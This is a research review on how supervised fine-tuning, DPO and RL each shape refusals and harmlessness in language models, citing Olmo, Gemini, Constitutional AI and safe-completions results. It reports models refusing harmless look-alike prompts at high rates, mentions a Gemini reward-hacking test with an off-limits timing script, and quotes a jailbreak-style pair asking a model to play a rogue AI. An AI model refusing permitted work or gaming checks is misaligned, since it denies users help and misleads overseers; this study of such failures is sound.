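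A toy example shows why the second prompt matters. Suppose a model refuses with probability $\sigma(s)$, where the score $s$ starts at −3 and rises by one weight if the wording is alarming and by another if the request is really harmful. Both weights start at zero, so the model initially refuses 5% of all prompts. Harmful training prompts have both features, so training on them alone raises both weights equally. When each reaches 3, the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 50% of alarming but harmless ones. Training on alarming but harmless prompts with helpful answers lowers the wording weight. With a wording weight of 0 and a harm weight of 6, the model still refuses 95% of harmful prompts but only 5% of alarming but harmless ones. SFT and DPO can both make this correction, because it comes from the prompts.

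Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, describe the same spillover in a real network. Let $m$ be the log-probability of refusing a look-alike minus that of answering it. One small SFT step of size $\eta$ on harmful prompts changes it by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big(\langle g_{\text{refuse}}, \bar g\rangle - \langle g_{\text{answer}}, \bar g\rangle\big)$$

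Here $\bar g$ is the combined gradient from the harmful prompts, and the other two are the gradients for refusing and for answering the look-alike. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, $\bar g$ was more similar to the gradient for refusing than to the one for answering. Training on correctly labelled harmful prompts can therefore make the model more likely to refuse look-alikes. The proposed remedy takes each look-alike's gradient and removes the few directions that dominate the gradients from harmful prompts.

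Plain SFT can teach a model much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests if the training data includes matched pairs of them. For *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts to remove the harm and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving them legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of such rewrites before safety training and 71% afterwards, although the training had included ordinary instructions.

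The researchers then replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless prompts based on these rewrites. Refusals of school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%, and refusals of a hard set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from nearly 100% to 59%. On one set of harmful prompts, the share that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%. Through imitation, the model had partly learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a few well-chosen prompts, but refusing 59% of the hard harmless set is still far too much for a useful assistant.

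### Refusing only part of a topic

Harmful and harmless requests can also concern the same subject. López-Ávila and colleagues at Multiverse Computing wanted a model that refuses to write political manipulation but still answers factual questions about the same election. Training Qwen3-8B on its own refusals raised its refusal rate on manipulative prompts from 9% to 85%, but also made it refuse most of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

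To mark the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, a generator turned each harmful training prompt into two requests on the same topic, a harmful paraphrase and a harmless counterpart. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless counterparts to some 32,000 refusals cut false refusals on new pairs to 4%, though the model also correctly refused slightly fewer harmful requests.

The method used no rejected responses. On harmful prompts the model imitated refusals, and on harmless ones a forward KL penalty kept its probabilities close to the original model's. Where the harmless answers came from may also have mattered. When the researchers replaced answers from another source with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself, false refusals on XSTest fell from 15% to 5%, while unsafe answers rose slightly.

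The company reported these figures itself. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, so the fall to 4% partly measures how well the model learned the boundary reflected in that generator's examples. The experiments cover one topic and mostly one model, and none compares the method with DPO.

### SFT and DPO on the same balanced prompts

*EVOREFUSE* (2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. It uses an automated search to write harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, such as a request for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused that request but answered when "dangerous" and "explode" were replaced with "bold" and "burst". For 3,000 starting prompts, GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. The researchers combined these pairs with a set of harmful prompts and trained the Llama model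 with either SFT or DPO. The table gives refusal rates according to a GPT classifier.

| Training | Harmful: HarmBench | Harmful: jailbreaks (JailbreakV) | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: SGTest | Harmless: EvoRefuse-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 10% | 15% | 66% |
| SFT, harmful prompts only | 100% | 81% | 55% | 54% | 98% |
| SFT, with look-alikes | 96% | 74% | 7% | 9% | 25% |
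| DPO, with look-alikes | 95% | 67% | 5% | 6% | 23% |

Adding harmless look-alikes cut SFT's false refusals on XSTest from 55% to 7%. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that having too few of these look-alikes caused this kind of error. Replacing SFT with DPO lowered the rate by only two more percentage points. DPO had slightly fewer false refusals on all three harmless sets, but it also refused fewer jailbreaks, so it seems to have made the model more likely to answer in general rather than better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

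SFT did nearly as well as DPO on the same balanced prompts. The result comes from one model, and SFT used twice DPO's learning rate, which could easily explain a difference of two or three points. All these tests treat refusing and answering as the only options, whereas OpenAI's safe-completions training rewards answers that are as helpful as safety allows.

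## Which training stage makes released models harmless

Developers train models for release on far more data than the matched small-scale tests used. After SFT, they usually apply preference optimisation and then reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks such as maths and code. Testing a model after each stage shows how harmless it was after SFT and whether the later stages made it more or less harmless.

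### Early results from OpenAI and Anthropic

In OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), SFT accounted for nearly all of the drop in toxicity. On a standard set of sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.233 for GPT-3 to 0.199 after SFT and 0.196 after RLHF. But offensive wording is a small part of harmlessness, and politely worded instructions for a break-in would also get a low toxicity score.

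Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, measured harmlessness more directly. They wanted good replies to harmful requests without asking people to write or label them, so they had a model correct itself. The model had been through RLHF for helpfulness only and often complied. For each harmful request, the procedure ran as follows:

1. The model answers. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
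2. An instruction asks the model to say what is harmful about its answer. It replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harm. The new version advises strongly against the idea.
4. The critique and revision repeat, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

The researchers collected four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones sometimes improved on it. They then ran SFT on a pretrained model, using all the revisions and the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts.

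Crowdworkers found the resulting model more harmless than the helpful-only RLHF model, but less harmless than an RLHF model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It was less helpful than either. A further RL stage produced a model significantly more harmless than all three. For that stage, a language model picked the less harmful of two responses according to a written principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices and on human choices about helpfulness.

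The crowdworkers were told to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. This counted against the older RLHF model, which tended to give stock replies. It should have favoured the supervised model, whose training examples were rarely evasive, so that model's lower score is fairly good evidence that training on comparisons improved harmlessness. But the helpful-only model, also trained on comparisons, became more harmful as its RLHF went on, according to a separate measure of harmfulness.

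### Gemini after SFT alone

More recent evidence from Google suggests that later stages add little. In June 2026 the Google DeepMind team behind the filtering experiments took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them on Gemini's own SFT data, with no later stage. They compared these models with the production versions on several kinds of test:

- Safety: how often the model answers harmful prompts unsafely, and how often it refuses harmless prompts that look harmful.
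- Alignment dilemmas: how often it makes the wrong decision in a single-prompt scenario, and how often it seems to notice that it is in a test.
- Reward hacking: how often it cheats when asked to speed up an algorithm, with a timing script that it may not edit.
- Ordinary use: how often unwanted behaviour appears in its answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of Google's AI Studio.

The SFT-only and production models behaved similarly across the tests. The team had expected a different result, and now regards SFT as a good place to intervene on safety. It warns against applying the result to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

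The finding is important because it comes from tests of large, current models that measured false refusals as well as harmful answers. SFT was enough to produce about the same level of harmlessness as the full pipeline. The later stages may still have changed harmlessness in ways that cancelled out. For instance, training on code and maths might have weakened refusals, while a safety reward restored them. Finding out would require testing the models between the later stages.

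### Open models stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its models after every training stage, which makes such tests possible. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that safety declined in the stages after SFT. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.4 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, after SFT, 94.4 after DPO and 94.7 after RL. On WildJailbreak, which mixes jailbreaks with harmless prompts in the same style, its score fell from 86.7 to 81.1 and then 78.8. Its score rose from 90.4 to 92.4 and then 93.3 on XSTest, which rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that resemble them. The 70-billion-parameter model lost only about two points on WildJailbreak.

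Results for the newer Olmo models are more mixed. Instruct versions answer directly, while Think versions reason first. The table shows average scores on the six safety benchmarks that Ai2 used during development, calculated from the scores in *Olmo 3* (2025). Higher is better.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
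| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.9 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The Instruct models' final average scores were two to three points lower than after SFT, and the Think models' were four to five points higher. Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more than these averages, for example in the Instruct models.

| Benchmark | 7B: SFT | 7B: DPO | 7B: RL | 32B: SFT | 32B: DPO | 32B: RL |
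|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 87.7% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 93.9% | 96.0% |
| Jailbreaks refused (WildJailbreak) | 80.9% | 72.5% | 69.1% | 83.5% | 51.5% | 60.5% |
| Jailbreaks refused (Do Anything Now) | 90.0% | 82.9% | 75.2% | 93.6% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| Harmless prompts answered (WildJailbreak) | 88.1% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 86.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

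DPO made both models safer on HarmBench but easier to jailbreak. In the larger model, refusals of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts fell by 32 points, while refusals of its harmless prompts fell from 13% to less than 1%. Ai2 weights the two sets of prompts equally, so the combined WildJailbreak score dropped by only about ten points. That trade might suit a developer worried about false refusals, but probably not one worried about determined attackers.

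The Think models had more room to improve, since the 7B version refused only 23% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts after SFT. Ai2 also lists a later 32B Think model, version 3.1, alongside the same SFT and DPO stages. It averages 83.6, compared with 68.8 for the first release, and refuses 72% of the harmful prompts instead of 26%. It also answers fewer of the harmless prompts, 92% instead of nearly all. The final stage can evidently make a model much more harmless when SFT has left it weak.

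The largest safety gain in Ai2's 7B models came from more imitation. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Ai2 built the Instruct model by continuing supervised fine-tuning from the Think model on about 2.2 million further examples without reasoning traces. The safety average rose from 65.8 to 89.5 before the model had trained on any rejected responses. Dropping the reasoning may explain some of this gain. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), switching reasoning on in four Qwen3 models raised the share of unsafe answers by 2 to 9 percentage points.

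The same researchers audited the 7B Olmo models with their own choice of prompts and judge. On SORRY-Bench, the base model answered 39.0% of harmful requests unsafely, and the Instruct model 3.0% after SFT, 5.3% after DPO and 3.9% after RL. On AILuminate, the rates were 35.4%, 4.8%, 8.9% and 9.8%, in the same order. A repeat run of the same SFT model gave 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% on AILuminate, so the difference between the SFT and final models could easily be noise on SORRY-Bench but is too large to be noise on AILuminate.

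Latif and colleagues' audit of the Think model found that DPO raised the share of unsafe answers from 8.9% to 12.2% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 18.2% on AILuminate, whereas Ai2's benchmark average improved slightly. Both results may be right, because Ai2's benchmarks contain many jailbreaks and the two teams used different judge models.

Ai2 also trained several models with RL directly on the base model, skipping SFT and DPO, which shows the effect of RL without demonstrations of refusal. The version trained to follow precise instructions answered 10.3% of SORRY-Bench requests unsafely, the maths version 35.1%, and the general version 55.7%, which is worse than the base model. RL alone did not reliably make the models harmless, and the results varied widely with the tasks it rewarded.

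### Why DPO made Olmo comply more

Sun, Conmy and Engels's 2026 workshop paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, follows Olmo 3 7B Instruct through the same stages with a broader test of about 44,000 questions. Each question pulls the answer towards one of two values, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health. A judge model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the scores into a ranking of 265 values. Values related to safety rose during SFT, fell during DPO and hardly moved during RL. They fell during DPO mostly because the model refused less often.

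*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the work, includes two experiments that help to explain the fall. In one, the researchers ran DPO on Olmo's SFT model using Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, the data in which Chehbouni and colleagues found few good refusals. The chosen response in each pair was safer than the rejected one, yet the model became less safe, probably because the chosen responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. The DPO loss compares only the two responses in each pair, not the better answer the model would have given. Poor demonstrations can therefore make a model less safe under preference optimisation too.

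In the other experiment, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on 16,000 of Ai2's pairs. Training on the swapped pairs strengthened the values associated with refusing, and had a larger effect than training on the original labels. This suggests that Ai2's labels unintentionally favoured compliance on balance. The researchers infer from the difference in size that making the SFT model safer was easier than undoing the safety it had already learned.

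Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found in *Anatomy of Post-Training* that DPO lowered refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, so the models had become more willing to answer in general. The researchers searched the preference data for the pairs responsible. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for this kind of analysis.

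They searched with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as declining a request. The researchers ran the chosen and rejected responses in each pair through the SFT model and noted which features were more active in each. They then grouped pairs with similar content and looked for groups in which either the chosen or the rejected responses consistently had more of some concept. These differences, measured before DPO, predicted about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed afterwards.

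The method found groups of preference pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and to find a dealer who sells a certain substance. The chosen response plays along, and the rejected one refuses. Another group contains requests for fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which the rejected responses politely decline to write. Those refusals were presumably unnecessary, but a model trained on enough such pairs may learn to avoid refusing more generally.

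In its September 2026 account of the work, Ai2 says that Goodfire traced part of the loss of safety to pairs that rewarded harmful compliance. The rest could come from displacement, the quality of the chosen responses, or ordinary pairs that reward helpfulness. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* had reported a related problem in the older OLMo 2, where the SFT model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction but the DPO model complied.

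Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. One was to remove the offending pairs, and another, reward shaping, changes the reward itself:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the trait is harmful compliance, with $s = 0.8$ for a compliant response and $s = 0$ for a refusal, and the compliant response's reward is higher by 1 before the correction. With $\lambda = 1$, that lead shrinks to 0.2. With $\lambda = 2$, it becomes −0.6, so the pair favours the refusal. Filtering can only stop a model from learning the trait from the pairs, while a large enough $\lambda$ trains the model against it.

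Reward shaping was the only fix that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful prompts without also refusing more harmless ones. It kept most of DPO's improvement in general ability. So the problem in these pipelines was largely what the preference pairs rewarded, and a developer who corrects for this can use DPO without losing the harmlessness gained in SFT.

The order of the stages limits how far such results apply. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so a single sequence cannot separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits. Olmo's DPO might have raised harmlessness if the SFT model had been worse at refusing, as it perhaps did for the Think versions. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that DPO's effect on models' opinions also depended on the SFT model. DPO strongly reinforced a stance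 that the SFT model already favoured, but only partly moved the model towards a stance it did not favour. PPO mostly preserved the values that SFT had taught.

### Rewarding safe answers in place of refusals

All these tests become harder to interpret when refusing is no longer the goal. Someone who asks how people break into email accounts may be a thief or want to protect an account, and a model that must either answer or refuse has to guess which. OpenAI's safe-completions training is based on whether the answer is safe to give, whatever the user's intention. A good reply might explain how phishing and reused passwords let attackers in, and how to guard against both, but leave out steps for attacking a particular person.

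*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a different role for each stage. In SFT, the model learns to reason about the text of OpenAI's safety policies before it answers. In RL, it earns reward for being helpful, either by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. Unsafe content lowers the reward in proportion to how serious it is, so a vague hint lowers it less than a working recipe does. A refusal that offers something useful can earn a higher reward than a bare refusal.

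OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with the earlier o3, and also ran controlled experiments. Safe-completions training improved safety on questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, made the remaining failures less severe and made the models considerably more helpful. These comparisons test the method as a whole, so they do not show how much of the gain SFT would have produced alone. However, the method uses RL to teach something that imitation teaches poorly, which is how much detail is safe to give. This is a matter of degree, and Askell and colleagues found the clearest advantage for learning from comparisons on tasks of that kind. A benchmark that counts refusals could score a model trained this way as less safe than before, even if none of its answers would help an attacker.

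### Refusals inherited from a teacher

A high safety score after SFT may overstate what imitation alone achieves if the demonstrations came from models that had themselves learned by comparing better and worse responses, as the refusals used by Bianchi and colleagues did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of Olmo's Instruct SFT data. Google DeepMind doesn't say who or what wrote the responses in Gemini's SFT data. If earlier Gemini models wrote many of them, much of the SFT-only models' harmlessness could come from their predecessors' preference training and RL. Google DeepMind's filtering experiments showed that a model readily picks up a teacher's traits through SFT.

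Wherever the demonstrations came from, the Gemini and Olmo results are strong evidence that a model can become harmless without seeing rejected responses in its own training. But they can't show that developers could do without preference data.

The two early projects come closer to testing that. People wrote most of InstructGPT's demonstrations, so another model's preference training contributed little to its drop in toxicity after SFT. In *Constitutional AI*, the model that wrote the demonstrations had been trained on comparisons about helpfulness but not about harm. Its safer replies came from written principles and from what it had learned about harm in pretraining. SFT on those replies produced a model more harmless than its teacher, so it cannot simply have inherited its harmlessness. Training on comparisons about harm improved it further. The teacher had also learned through RLHF to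 follow instructions, a skill it needed to criticise its own answers.

Inheritance also complicates the case against DPO. For part of Olmo's preference data, GPT-4.1 judged four responses by various models, and Ai2 kept the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. Ai2 made sure that two of the four came from smaller or older models. If even the best response complied more with a harmful request than Olmo's SFT model would have, DPO could have passed on another model's weakness, as it did with Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Olmo may therefore have lost some of its safety after SFT because of which models' responses Ai2 chose, and training on the same responses with a different loss function might have had the same effect.
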